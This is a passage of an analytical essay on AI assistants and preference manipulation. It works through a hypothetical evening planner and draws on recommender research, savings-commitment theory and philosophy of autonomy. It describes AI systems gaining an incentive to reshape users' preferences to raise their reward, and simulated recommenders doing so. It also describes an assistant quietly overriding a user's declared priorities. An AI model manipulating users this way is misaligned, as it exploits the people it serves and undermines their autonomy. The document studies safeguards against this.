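The evening planner can face the same temptation. Suppose a gripping new series rates 0.1 for health, 0 for family and 1.0 for entertainment. It scores 0.25 with the user's declared priorities and 0.52 with the behaviour-fitted weights, while exercise scores 0.42 and 0.21. Suppose also that a month of the series would change what she sincerely wants from the first set of weights to the second. The planner can propose exercise all year, or the series all year. The table adds up the average evening's score for each of 12 months:

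| How the designers score the year | Exercise | Series | Rewards changing her? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By her preferences at the time | 5.04 | 5.97 | Yes |
| By her preferences at the end | 5.04 | 6.24 | Yes |
| By her preferences at the start | 5.04 | 3.00 | No |
| By the next month only | 0.42 | 0.25 | No |

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained for long-term engagement resemble the first row, because they count each click when it happens. Ordinary training on human feedback is closer to the second row, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

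Looking less far ahead helps in this example because, under the first scoring rule, changing her preferences improves the planner's score only if it looks at least three months ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a simple class of cases with two possible sets of preferences. If the new preferences would bring a higher average reward in the long run, a system scored on current preferences will have an incentive to produce them once it looks far enough ahead. But a short horizon can create other incentives. Clickbait brings immediate reward but reduces the user's trust later, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

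The mathematics also cannot establish which influence is bad, because the same numbers, with the labels swapped, could describe a planner that gets a reluctant user to love running.

### Why the cautious rule recommends doing so little

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring a system and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. Their most cautious proposal, *ParetoUD*, accepts a system only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the systems that pass, it picks one that can't be improved under one set of preferences without becoming worse under another.

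Suppose the user would split her evenings equally between exercise and the series without the planner. Her average would be 0.335 by her declared priorities and 0.365 by the behaviour-fitted weights. More exercise would raise the first average and lower the second, and more of the series would do the opposite. If these are the only two plans, the planner must leave her split unchanged.

The rule allows improvements that both versions of her would welcome. A walk with her family, rated 0.4 for health, 0.8 for family and 0.4 for entertainment, scores 0.52 with either set of weights. But an action must be acceptable under every set of preferences she could come to have, including those she would have only if the planner manipulated her. If the planner could turn her against her family, that version of her could veto the walk too. A more persuasive assistant may therefore have fewer permitted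 actions, even if it never tries to persuade anyone.

### Does a declaration become a target?

A system that must stay close to a user's declared priorities can have an incentive to change them. Suppose designers reward the evening planner according to the behaviour-fitted weights, because these predict which plans the user accepts, but impose a hard limit of 0.1 on how far the planner's own weights may move from her declared priorities. The limit keeps the weight on health at 0.4 or more, so the planner proposes exercise, which earns a reward of 0.21. If she agrees to lower health to 0.4 and raise entertainment to 0.3, the planner can weight them at 0.3 and 0.4. It can then propose ordinary television, which doubles its reward to 0.42.

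A soft pull creates a similar incentive, because the penalty shrinks if the declaration moves towards the weights the planner would otherwise use. In both cases, the incentive exists only if the training horizon includes her next review, the planner's conduct can affect her answer, and the reward favours something that her declaration restrains.

This can happen even if the planner doesn't understand any of it. If a company tests ten wordings of the review question and keeps the one followed by the most engagement, it may well pick the wording that persuades people to skip the gym.

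The designers can remove the direct incentive by always scoring plans with her original declaration, as in the third row of the table. But Carroll and colleagues show that if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers record his preferences, the AI has a reason to pull him back whenever he begins to have doubts. Asking him again from time to time may not help, because he may sincerely repeat what the AI has kept him believing.

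An assistant held to a person's original priorities can also lead the person to reject them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant scored on his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Similarly, the evening planner could send its user to the gym so often that she comes to loathe it, and still get a perfect score on her original priorities.

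A compromise is to score each plan with the priorities on record when the planner proposed it, end each scoring period before the next review, and leave the review to a separate program. The planner's score then doesn't directly benefit from the person declaring new priorities, though the planner could still influence the person by accident.

### A budget for influence

Another approach is to limit the change in the person. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a *bounded-influence constraint*, which compares her expected preferences under the assistant's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

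$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max} \text{ at every step}, \qquad \sum_t \Delta(t) \le B$$

Here $d$ is some measure of distance, $\delta_{\max}$ is the most her preferences may differ from the baseline at any step, and $B$ is the limit on the total.

Kanwal and Tran describe the first bound as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it is a stronger limit, on distance from the baseline. If $\delta_{\max}$ is 0.1, the planner can't move her by 0.1 one month and another 0.1 the next, because she would then be 0.2 from the baseline.

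How much of the budget a change uses depends on its size and how long it lasts. Suppose $B$ is 0.6, each step is a month, and the distance is the largest change in any weight. If the planner lowers her weight on health by 0.05 and the weight stays there, this uses 0.05 of the budget every month. The budget runs out after a year, and the planner breaks the rule in month 13 without having done anything new. A change of 0.1 that disappears after six months also uses the whole budget.

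The constraint also compares averages, so if a planner were equally likely to make her care more or less about health by the same amount, the measured influence would be zero. Kanwal and Tran present the scheme as a sketch and leave the distance, the bounds and the baseline for others to choose.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested a soft penalty for influencing users' preferences. They trained a model on simulated users' histories to predict how their preferences would change under a new recommender. They then trained recommenders whose reward also depended on how well the chosen items suited what the users wanted at the start and what they would have come to want if the recommendations had been random.

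| Recommender | Score by current preferences | By starting preferences | By preferences after random recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Looks far ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks far ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised long-term recommender got the most engagement by shifting simulated users' preferences in ways that made them more predictable, and its choices were worthless when judged by the preferences those users started with. The penalty largely prevented this but cut engagement by about 30%. It worked nearly as well when the recommender learned only from the predictive model and never from the simulated users, which matters because nobody would want to train a manipulative recommender on real people first.

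Carroll and colleagues built the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded. These results show that the method can work under that condition, but not how often manipulating real people would be rewarded. The penalised recommender's training objective also included the measures in the last two columns, so its high scores there are unsurprising.

### Influence compared with what?

Both methods need a baseline, and a bad one can make them harmful. Suppose the evening planner's user would, after a year, give health a different weight depending on what she had done instead of using the planner. One version of the planner has helped her enjoy exercise, so she now gives health 0.55. Another has talked her into television, so she gives it 0.30. With a maximum gap of 0.1, the baseline decides which planner is acceptable:

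| Baseline | Her weight on health after a year | Helpful planner (0.55) | Television planner (0.30) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Her original declaration | 0.50 | Allowed | Blocked |
| No assistant | 0.35 | Blocked | Allowed |
| The course she was already on | 0.30 | Blocked | Allowed |
| A good personal trainer | 0.60 | Allowed | Blocked |

Using no assistant as the baseline would rule out the help she asked for and allow the harm, even though it sounds neutral. Her existing course would be an even worse baseline, because she installed the planner to change it. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline without intervention is inadequate when a person's current course already involves something like addiction.

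"No assistant" is also hard to define. Without the planner, she might use a video app that is even better at keeping her on the sofa. The 2022 simulations used a random recommender to represent having no recommender, but people without a planner don't choose how to spend their evenings at random.

A human tutor or trainer is a better comparison for an assistant whose job is to change people, and Kanwal and Tran suggest this comparison for education. People accept that a piano teacher will change their taste in music. But designers would have to decide which trainer to imitate, and to choose a good one they would first have to decide which changes are good. A trainer who is paid by the session, for example, has a motive to make clients dependent.

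Her original declaration does well as a baseline in the table only because her life stayed the same. If she had a baby and came to care more about family, this baseline would attribute the change to the planner. Researchers who study side effects in simpler AI systems have met the same problem. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) notes that a baseline fixed at the starting state treats all natural change as a side effect, and *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) warns that a poor baseline can give a system a reason to interfere with events it didn't cause. A planner with that incentive might try to persuade her to return to her old priorities after she has the baby.

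*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes a different flaw in the inaction baseline, which can lead a system to finish its task and then undo the results to return things to how they would have been without it. The helpful planner might teach its user to like running, then later put her off it. Designers can prevent this by comparing each step with what would happen if the system stopped acting from that point on. However, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) points out that some undoing is desirable, such as preventing delayed harm, and this stepwise baseline removes the incentive for that too. The planner would also treat the results of all past influence as its new starting point, much like a limit that re-centres every month.

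Ashton and Franklin object that none of these comparisons account for whether the person welcomes the change. They propose asking about *meta-preferences* (preferences about one's own preferences) and getting consent before making a recommendation that is likely to change the person's preferences. The evening planner could ask its user at the start, "May I try to make you enjoy exercise more?" and "May I try to make you enjoy television more?" If she says yes to the first and no to the second, the designers could allow a large gap from the baseline toward exercise and almost none toward television.

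This makes the choice of baseline less important, because a welcome change no longer has to look small. The designers would still need to estimate what the planner had caused, and the experiment with reminders could provide that estimate for users on average. Ashton and Franklin add that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences but can still be influenced. A planner could first persuade her that wanting to exercise is a form of vanity, and then ask her permission again.

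## When does a hard limit do better than a soft pull?

Economists have studied a version of this question for decades, mostly in research on saving. Someone who expects to be tempted to spend can lock money away in advance, but she may then be short of cash when her car breaks down. How much she should lock away depends on how much of her later desire to spend comes from temptation rather than need. The evening planner's user has the same problem, since she skips some workouts because she is tired and others because she is tempted to stay on the sofa.

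### An earlier self and a later self

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2005) treats such a person as two decision-makers: an earlier self who decides which options to leave open, and a later self who chooses among them. The later self knows how much she needs to spend now, which the earlier self didn't, but she is also tempted to spend more than she needs.

To apply this to evenings, suppose the user divides 10 free hours a week between television, $c$, and exercise, $k$. Let $\theta$ be her real need for television in a given week, which is higher when work has exhausted her. The earlier self wants to maximise $\theta U(c) + W(k)$, where $U$ and $W$ measure how much good each activity does. The later self maximises $\theta U(c) + \beta W(k)$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. A lower $\beta$ means stronger temptation. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the coefficient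 in KL regularization.) Only the later self observes $\theta$, so no rule can allow extra television just for exhausting weeks.

Dividing the later self's formula by β shows that she behaves like an untempted person whose need is $\theta/\beta$. Suppose ordinary weeks have a need of 0.8, exhausting weeks have a need of 1.2, and both are equally common. If β is 0.6, she acts in an ordinary week as if her need were 0.8/0.6 = 1.33, which is more than the real need in an exhausting week. Any extra television that the earlier self allowed for exhausting weeks would then tempt her in ordinary weeks too.

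Amador and colleagues prove that in such cases the earlier self should remove the choice altogether. The threshold is the lower need divided by the higher one, here 0.8/1.2 = 0.67. If needs varied more widely, between 0.5 and 1.5, the threshold would fall to 0.33, because flexibility would be worth more. The next table works out the best options when $U$ and $W$ are logarithms:

| β | Television with no limit: ordinary week, exhausting week | Best options to leave open |
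| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 4.7 hours, 5.7 hours | 4.4 or 5.5 hours |
| 0.75 | 5.2 hours, 6.2 hours | 4.7 or 5.6 hours |
| 0.6 | 5.7 hours, 6.7 hours | 5 hours only |

In the first row, the earlier self gets exactly what she wants in both kinds of week. The later self would like slightly more than 4.4 hours in an ordinary week, but not as much as 5.5. In the second row, temptation is strong enough that the later self would take the 5.5 hours every week. The earlier self has to make both options a little more generous than she would like so that the later self chooses differently in the two kinds of week. In the third row, getting the later self to choose differently does more harm than good.

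### Why the most extreme choices meet a limit

Real needs vary by degrees, so suppose $\theta$ can be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 with equal probability, and β is 0.8. In a week when $\theta$ is above 1.2, the later self acts as if her need were above 1.5, which is higher than it ever gets. The earlier self therefore gains nothing by letting her choose more television when $\theta$ is 1.4 than when it is 1.3. Amador and colleagues prove that if needs have an upper bound, then whatever their distribution, the best rule gives all the most extreme weeks the same option. For saving, this means the best rule always includes a minimum amount.

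The limit applies to more than the weeks that are obviously excessive. If it starts to bind at a need of $\theta_p$, then

$$\theta_p = \beta \times \text{the average need in weeks at or above } \theta_p$$

With these numbers $\theta_p$ is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.0, so the limit binds in half of all weeks. It allows 5.6 hours of television, which is what the earlier self would choose for a week with a need of 1.25. That is, the limit should suit the average of the weeks in which it applies, so it is too strict when the need is 1.5 and too loose when the need is 1.0.

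A simple limit with complete freedom below it isn't always the best rule. It is best if and only if, up to $\theta_p$, the probability density $f$ of needs never falls too steeply:

$$\theta\,\frac{f'(\theta)}{f(\theta)} \ge -\frac{2-\beta}{1-\beta}$$

When β is 0.8, the right-hand side is −6, so a need that is 1% greater can be at most about 6% less common. The even spread above easily meets this condition, and weaker temptation makes it easier to meet. When the condition fails, the earlier self can do better by also removing some options in the middle. People who would have chosen those options then choose one above or below the gap, and if lower needs are much more common than higher ones, most of them move towards less television.

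Jia (2026), in *Random Cap*, gives a simple example of a useful gap in the weights a planner allows. Suppose a user's true weight on entertainment is either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability, and temptation raises the weight she would choose by 0.1. If the planner offers only 0.4 and 0.9, she picks her true weight each time. No cap achieves this, because a cap low enough to hold her at 0.4 when that is her true weight also holds her there when her true weight is 0.9.

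Limits have another advantage if resisting temptation takes effort. Amador and colleagues extend their model to include this effort and show that it strengthens the case for a simple minimum. A planner that leaves television off the list saves its user the effort of turning it down, even on evenings when she would have gone to the gym anyway. A soft pull that only ranks television second doesn't save her that effort.

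### A cap against a pull

Savings theory mostly compares limits with other limits. To compare a limit with a soft pull, consider a different user of the planner, who declared a weight of 0.5 on entertainment. Her true weight $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, so her declared weight is the average of the possible values. Her behaviour overstates the true weight by a fixed amount $b$, so the planner reads $\theta + b$ from her log. It can use this reading in four ways, which we can compare by their mean squared error (the average squared gap between the weight the planner uses and the true one).

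If the planner follows her behaviour, it is always wrong by $b$, so the mean squared error is $b^2$. If it ignores her behaviour and uses 0.5, that error is the variance of the true weight, 1/12 (about 0.0833).

With a hard limit, the planner follows her behaviour up to a cap. The best cap equals the average true weight of the cases it affects, just as the savings limit did. Those cases run from a true weight of cap − $b$ up to 1, so cap = (cap − $b$ + 1)/2, which gives a cap of $1-b$. True weights below $1-2b$ are unaffected and still have an error of $b$. Above that, the error runs evenly from $b$ down to $-b$. The mean squared error is therefore

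$$b^2(1-2b) + \int_{-b}^{b} u^2\,du = b^2 - \tfrac{4}{3}b^3$$

for any $b$ up to 0.5.

With a soft pull, the planner uses $s(\theta+b) + (1-s)\times 0.5$, where $s$ is the share that behaviour gets, as in the squared penalty described earlier. This shrinks real differences between people as well as the bias, so the mean squared error has two parts:

$$\frac{(1-s)^2}{12} + s^2b^2$$

It is smallest when $s = 1/(1+12b^2)$, where it equals $b^2/(1+12b^2)$. The results for a small and a large bias are:

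| Rule | $b$ = 0.1 | $b$ = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow behaviour | 0.0100 | 0.1600 |
| Cap at $1-b$ | 0.0087 | 0.0747 |
| Best soft pull to 0.5 | 0.0089 | 0.0548 |
| Ignore behaviour | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

The cap does slightly better when the bias is small, and the pull does clearly better when it is large, with the crossover at a bias of about 0.14. With a bias of 0.1, the cap affects only the top fifth of cases, where a high reading is most likely to be an overstatement. With a bias of 0.4, it affects four fifths of cases and gives them all a weight of 0.6. This discards most of what behaviour could have revealed, whereas the pull keeps about a third of every difference.

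Subtracting the bias $b$ from the reading is simpler than either rule and works better. The designers had to know $b$ to place the cap and tune the pull, and if they know it, subtracting it leaves no error. Even a rough estimate would be worth subtracting. If the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2, subtracting 0.1 gives a mean squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0154 for the best cap and 0.0161 for the best pull. The designers can't get such an estimate from her log, but they might get one from her ratings on the mornings after.

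### What happens when the user pushes back

The comparison so far assumes that the user behaves the same way whichever rule the planner follows. But a user who knows the rule can work around it, which is the main reason the theory favours caps.

Suppose the bias is 0.4, her true weight is 0.2, and in the evenings she wants the planner to use 0.6. With the best soft pull, the planner would use 0.53. She can correct for this by turning down even walks she would have enjoyed, until her behaviour implies a weight of 0.79. The planner then pulls that back to the 0.6 she wanted, which is three times her true weight. Subtraction fails in the same way, because she can add back whatever the planner takes off. A cap gives her no reason to exaggerate, because she already gets any weight she wants below it and can't get a higher one by exaggerating.

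But she can exaggerate only so far. Suppose the most extreme record she can produce reads as $1+b$, the highest reading that honest behaviour ever gives. The soft pull then acts as a badly placed cap, stopping her at 1.04 when the bias is 0.1 and at 0.81 when it is 0.4. Its mean squared error rises from 0.0089 to 0.0097 in the first case and from 0.0548 to 0.0890 in the second, so a well-placed cap now has the lower error in both.

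This is an instance of a general result in *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008), which studies a principal who relies on a better-informed but biased agent and can't pay the agent to be honest. Alonso and Matouschek show that choosing a decision rule is then equivalent to choosing a set of permitted decisions, from which the agent picks a favourite. Likewise, a user who understands the planner's formula, however elaborate, is choosing from a list of outcomes. Alonso and Matouschek also show that the best list is an unbroken range when the two parties' preferences are close enough. For an even spread and a bias of 0.1, Jia cites an earlier proof that the best rule is a cap, which in the planner's terms is the 0.9 used above.

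The argument requires some knowledge of how common different true weights are. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) ask what a principal can guarantee without that knowledge, so they judge each rule by its worst case. They prove that, for a bias $b$ of up to 0.5, no fixed limit has a lower worst-case loss than complete freedom, whose worst-case loss is $b^2$. The cap at $1-b$ has the same worst-case loss, so it does no harm by this standard, but its average benefit depends on the distribution of true weights.

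Random limits can give a better guarantee than fixed ones. The best rule that He and colleagues find always offers one low default, never offers the options just above it, and sometimes adds a range of higher options with randomly chosen endpoints. By their formula, this lowers the worst case from 0.16 to about 0.126 when the bias is 0.4, but makes almost no difference when it is 0.1. Jia finds that when the principal knows only the average, a random cap beats any fixed one. An evening planner whose limits changed at random would be hard to explain to its user, so these results are more useful for showing the weakness of fixed limits than as a design.

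Uncertainty about the bias is less of a problem. He and colleagues show that their rule still gives the best guarantee when the principal knows only the largest bias the agent might have. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* finds that if large errors are much worse than small ones, the principal should set one cap for all agents instead of offering different terms to sort them by bias. A company might then not need to identify which users are most easily tempted.

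Other work in the same tradition softens the limit:

- **A price for crossing it.** Ambrus and Egorov start from Amador and colleagues' savings model and show that penalties for early withdrawal can be part of the best contract. Depositors who face a real emergency pay the penalty, which is a waste, but they can at least reach their money.
- **An escape clause.** *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification* lets the principal check the agent's reasons at a cost. When checking is cheap enough, the best rule is a limit that the agent may exceed if a check supports the request.

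The escape clause suits an assistant well. A planner that can read its user's calendar could check that she worked until nine and allow her an evening off without counting it as giving in to temptation.

### When the declaration is wrong

In the comparison above, the user declared exactly the average of the possible true weights. People who flatter themselves may declare less entertainment than they really value. Suppose the true weights still run from 0 to 1, and the pull keeps the same strength, but its target is now the mistaken declaration. Suppose also that the designers place the cap at a fixed distance above the declaration, so that it moves when the declaration does. The user behaves honestly again:

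| Declared weight on entertainment | $b$ = 0.1: cap | $b$ = 0.1: pull | $b$ = 0.4: cap | $b$ = 0.4: pull |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0.0153 | 0.0056 | 0.0933 | 0.0361 |
| 0.5 | 0.0087 | 0.0089 | 0.0747 | 0.0548 |
| 0.7 | 0.0100 | 0.0132 | 0.0880 | 0.1081 |

If a user declares too low a weight for entertainment, the soft pull does far better than the cap. Her behaviour overstates the weight and her declaration understates it, so mixing the two cancels part of both errors. The cap becomes so low that it blocks many people who really do value entertainment. If she declares too high a weight, the cap does better because the pull combines two overstatements. When the bias is small, the cap is then so high that it never binds, but this does no harm.

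If errors of 0.2 in either direction are equally likely, the pull has a lower average error than the cap at both levels of bias (0.0094 against 0.0127, and 0.0721 against 0.0907). Exaggeration would raise the pull's errors in the top row to 0.0095 and 0.0769, which are still lower than the cap's.

The theoretical case for caps assumes that they are well placed. It gets weaker when designers measure the limit from a number that the user typed in once and may have got wrong. A wider limit or better information about where to put it might help.

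### Savers who chose the wrong commitment

In these models, the earlier self knows how strong her temptation will be, but real people often don't. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) tested what happens when people design their own restrictions. The experiment began with 913 people in low- and middle-income areas of the southern Philippines, nearly all of them women who managed their household's budget. A local bank's marketers helped them plan for a large expense, such as school fees or house repairs. The median goal was 2,400 pesos, slightly more than a typical household's weekly income.

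The bank then offered a randomly chosen half of the sample an account that committed them to regular deposits, usually weekly. Anyone who fell three deposits behind would lose the account and pay a penalty to charity. Clients chose their own penalty, with a minimum of 150 or 250 pesos, roughly a day's wage. A quarter of the sample could choose an account that blocked withdrawals until they reached a date or an amount they had set. The remaining quarter got no commitment offer.

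On average, people offered the deposit account, including those who turned it down, saved 429 pesos more at the bank than people who got no offer, whose savings rose by only 27 pesos. Marketers reached 423 people with the offer and 114 accepted, but 63 of those (55%) defaulted. Thirty-five of the defaulters never made a deposit after the opening one, and 31 lost their whole balance to the penalty. The other 51 clients completed their plans.

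John's explanation is that many people chose a penalty too small to change their behaviour. Suppose a woman earns 1,000 pesos in each of two periods and wants something that costs 1,600 pesos but is worth 2,000 to her. She has to save 600 in the first period. She has a 10% chance of losing her income in the second and having only the savings to live on. Saving therefore brings her an expected later benefit of 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 600 = 960 pesos. If temptation makes her count later benefits at 40% of their value, she sees only 384 pesos of benefit for a cost of 600, and needs a penalty of at least 216 to make her save. But if she expects to count them at 50%, she will think 120 is enough. When the time comes, she pays the 120 and saves nothing, which leaves her worse off than if she had never signed up.

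The data fit this fairly well. Four fifths of clients chose the minimum penalty. Clients were most likely to default if their answers to questions about taking money now or later showed a bias towards the present, but they said they felt little temptation. People with the same bias who knew they were easily tempted tended to turn the account down.

Emergencies were too rare to explain the pattern, since they struck about 3% of people a week and nearly a third of clients stopped right after opening the account. Arguments at home may explain some of it, because clients with less say over the household budget were more likely to default. When the bank later offered clients a second round, 71% of the defaulters declined, as did 35% of those who had succeeded.

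The deposit account is closer to a soft pull than to a hard limit, because clients could pay to stop saving. The account that blocked withdrawals was a harder limit, but it did nothing to make clients deposit, and people could misjudge it too. Of 39 clients who locked up their money until they reached a target amount, two reached it. Most of the rest never deposited anything after the opening balance, so the bank held their money indefinitely. John suggests that stronger commitments may do more good on average but also carry a greater risk of harm, and the deposit account, with three times the average effect on savings, supports this.

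### Where an assistant differs from a savings account

The comparison with saving holds in the ways that matter most to the theory. The planner's user sets her priorities at a calm moment and makes her choices at a tempting one. In between she learns things that her earlier self couldn't have known, such as how tired she would be, and the planner can't easily tell that tiredness from temptation. Amador and colleagues note that their results depend on there being a disagreement and not on its source, and they apply them to parents and children as well as to one person at two times. (Whether the earlier self has any right to overrule the later one is a separate question.)

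A locked account keeps the money out of reach, but a hard limit on a planner only controls what the planner assumes and proposes, so the user can still pick up the remote control. Mistakes therefore do less harm than they did to John's savers, since a bad limit leads to some unhelpful suggestions rather than the loss of a day's wage. The limit is also less effective, and if the planner becomes too strict, she may stop opening it, which would leave the limit with no effect at all.

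The case against soft pulls also assumes that users understand the planner's formula and exaggerate their choices to influence it. Most people who choose television on a Tuesday are not trying to influence a weight they have never seen. For them, the comparison that assumes honest choices is more relevant, and it favours the soft pull when temptation is strong. But some users will learn to exaggerate. A user who notices that the planner keeps suggesting the gym may start to dismiss every workout on sight, which exaggerates her preference even if she doesn't think of it that way. Showing users their learned weights is desirable for other reasons, but it probably makes such exaggeration easier.

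Finally, the earlier self in the theory knows how her needs vary and sets the limit accordingly. A settings page that asks only for three weights doesn't collect this information, so the designers have to guess how wide the limit should be. The best limit suits the average of the weeks in which it applies, so they could ask the user, "In weeks when you're too tired for your usual plan, how much exercise would you still want to do?" Her answer would give the planner a minimum for bad weeks, and the planner could leave her free to choose anything above that.

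## Does a hard limit protect autonomy or preserve mistakes?

Savings theory is about how best to enforce the earlier self's judgement, and it doesn't explain why that self should have authority over the later one. Suppose the evening planner's user filled in a form declaring her priorities a year ago. She still tends to choose television in the evenings, and a hard limit of 0.1 keeps the planner's weight on health at 0.4. The planner could be seen as doing what she asked, even though she finds it hard, or as making her live by an old form.

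### Breaking a rule and repealing it

In a 1971 article, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting to watch television, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. His best-known example is an addict who craves a drug but doesn't want the craving to decide what he does. When this addict takes the drug, he acts on a desire he has disowned. The planner's user may have disowned her wish for television in the same way, if she declared 0.5 for health because she knew she would be tempted at nine in the evening.

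People who expect to give in to temptation can also remove the choice in advance. The philosopher Jon Elster named his book on this kind of precommitment, *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards it. Ulysses told the crew to ignore his pleas, so untying him would have meant disobeying him. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2021) gives an everyday example. Someone wants five minutes on social media but knows he will want thirty once he logs on, so he first installs an app that will log him off after five.

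Pettigrew describes autonomy as self-authorship, which suggests the best argument for a limit. A manager might tell her secretary to keep Fridays free and then accept three Friday meetings herself. She is entitled to break her own rule. But if the secretary concludes that the rule no longer applies and starts booking Fridays, the secretary has repealed it, and the manager may not find out for weeks. An assistant repeals its user's rule in the same way if it lowers the weight on health after she spends several evenings watching television. Franklin and colleagues point out that people also have preferences about how their preferences form, and cite an argument that subliminal influence violates autonomy because the person can't understand why she wants what she wants. Changing the weights without telling the user has a similar fault, because her evenings change and she doesn't know why.

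But a declaration doesn't always express a second-order desire. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything and would like to value it slightly less. Similarly, a user who worries too much about her diet might declare 0.5 for health because that is how much she cares, while wishing she cared less. A limit around 0.5 would then work against her second-order desire.

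Even a real second-order desire may not deserve priority over an ordinary one. Pettigrew repeats a standard objection to Frankfurt, that when the two levels conflict, it isn't clear why the lower one should change rather than the higher. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak preference about one's preferences shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. For example, a vague wish to be sportier is a poor reason to overrule someone's love of films. These objections weaken the case for holding the user to 0.5, but they don't justify changing the number without telling her. The assistant should ask first, as a secretary should even if he thinks the Friday rule is silly.

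### When the declaration deserves little respect

The user may have stated her priorities before she found out that the gym bores her. She may have copied them from her sister or a magazine. Or she may have moved three sliders until they added up to 1, just to get past the set-up page. She did not take sides against a temptation in any of these cases, so the comparison with Ulysses fails.

A limit could also hide such a mistake. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that making a choice can change what people prefer, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. If the planner sends her to the gym for a year because she carelessly declared 0.5, she may come to value the gym. She would then confirm the declaration at her next review, and nobody could tell whether it had been right from the start.

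Her approval afterwards is therefore weak evidence for the limit, and it would be equally weak evidence for a planner that had followed her preference for the sofa. Pettigrew considers someone with a free evening who reasons, "If I go for a run, I'll be glad I did it, so I'll go." He points out that this doesn't show she must run, because she might be just as glad to have watched a film. He also discusses a harder case, based on work by the philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A government manipulates a man into adopting a child he didn't want, and he comes to love the child so much that he is glad he was manipulated. His approval comes from the change that the manipulation caused. In a later paper on nudging, Pettigrew accepts that this problem defeats the usual test of asking people afterwards, and looks for a replacement.

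Paul calls experiences like becoming a parent *transformative*. They teach a person something she couldn't have learned in any other way, and they change what she values. Suppose the planner's user has a baby and would now weigh health, family and entertainment at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The limit holds the planner at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. If a quiet evening with the baby rates 0.1 for health, 0.6 for family and 0.1 for entertainment, these are the totals:

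| Weights | Exercise | Evening with the baby |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her new priorities | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| The planner's weights at the limit | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The planner suggests the gym, although she values the evening at home more than twice as much. She can correct this by stating new priorities, but someone with a newborn may not do so for months.

The designers could try to predict the change from data on how other parents' priorities shifted. Pettigrew defends this sort of reasoning, in which a person assigns probabilities to the values she might come to have. Paul objects that someone who decides this way defers to other people's values and so becomes alienated from her own choice. The objection is stronger when a company defers on her behalf. A pregnancy is a good reason for the planner to ask the user about her priorities earlier than usual, but not to assume that her answer would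 match the average parent's.

### A share for each self

Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group made up of her past, present and future selves. The self making a decision should use a weighted average of what all of them value. The planner's totals are proportional to its weights, so averaging two selves' totals is the same as averaging their weights. If the self who declared a health weight of 0.5 counts for two thirds and a later self who sincerely prefers 0.2 counts for one third, the resulting weight is 0.4.

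Many philosophers would give no weight to what a past self wanted. Richard Brandt thought it strange for someone to base a decision partly on what he wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew replies with the case of Blandine, who spent her youth practising music instead of seeing friends, and has just lost interest in music and taken up physics. She also studied hard in those years in case music didn't pay, and earned good grades. Pettigrew argues that a self who benefits from an earlier self's sacrifices may, and sometimes must, give some weight to what the earlier self cared about. By this argument, the planner's user might owe something to the self who got her through months of painful physiotherapy, but little to the self who moved three sliders.

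Pettigrew also gives a smaller share of the decision to selves who have fewer memories and beliefs in common with the self who is deciding, and to those with very different values. The reduction for different values could set the width of a limit. If the later self's share is fixed, the planner allows the same fraction of every departure, as a soft pull does. A hard limit of 0.1 requires a share that shrinks as the gap between the two selves' weights grows. The later self has all of the say at a gap of 0.1, half at 0.2 and a third at 0.3. The width is therefore the largest disagreement at which the user would still let her later self decide alone. She could answer a question about that more easily than one about "a maximum deviation of 0.1".

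Pettigrew has a good reason to let a later self's share shrink as its values move away from the present self's. His example is Fernando, who can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that by retirement he will want to leave that money to his children. If the later Fernando had a fixed share, he could always outweigh the present Fernando by caring intensely enough.

But the weighting doesn't determine where the limit should be centred. Each of Pettigrew's selves measures distance from its own values. On the day she sets up the planner, the user's rule keeps health within 0.1 of 0.5. A year later it is the later self's turn, and the same rule keeps health within 0.1 of 0.2:

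| Whose turn it is | Health, family, entertainment | Exercise | Television |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The self who declared | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| The later self | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The user's two selves agree on how far the assistant's learned preferences may move, yet they still choose opposite ways to spend the evening. Pettigrew also finds that rationality places very few requirements on how much say each self gets, so designers can't calculate the right limit from his theory. They have to ask the user how much say she wants to give each self, and decide whether she can change her answer.

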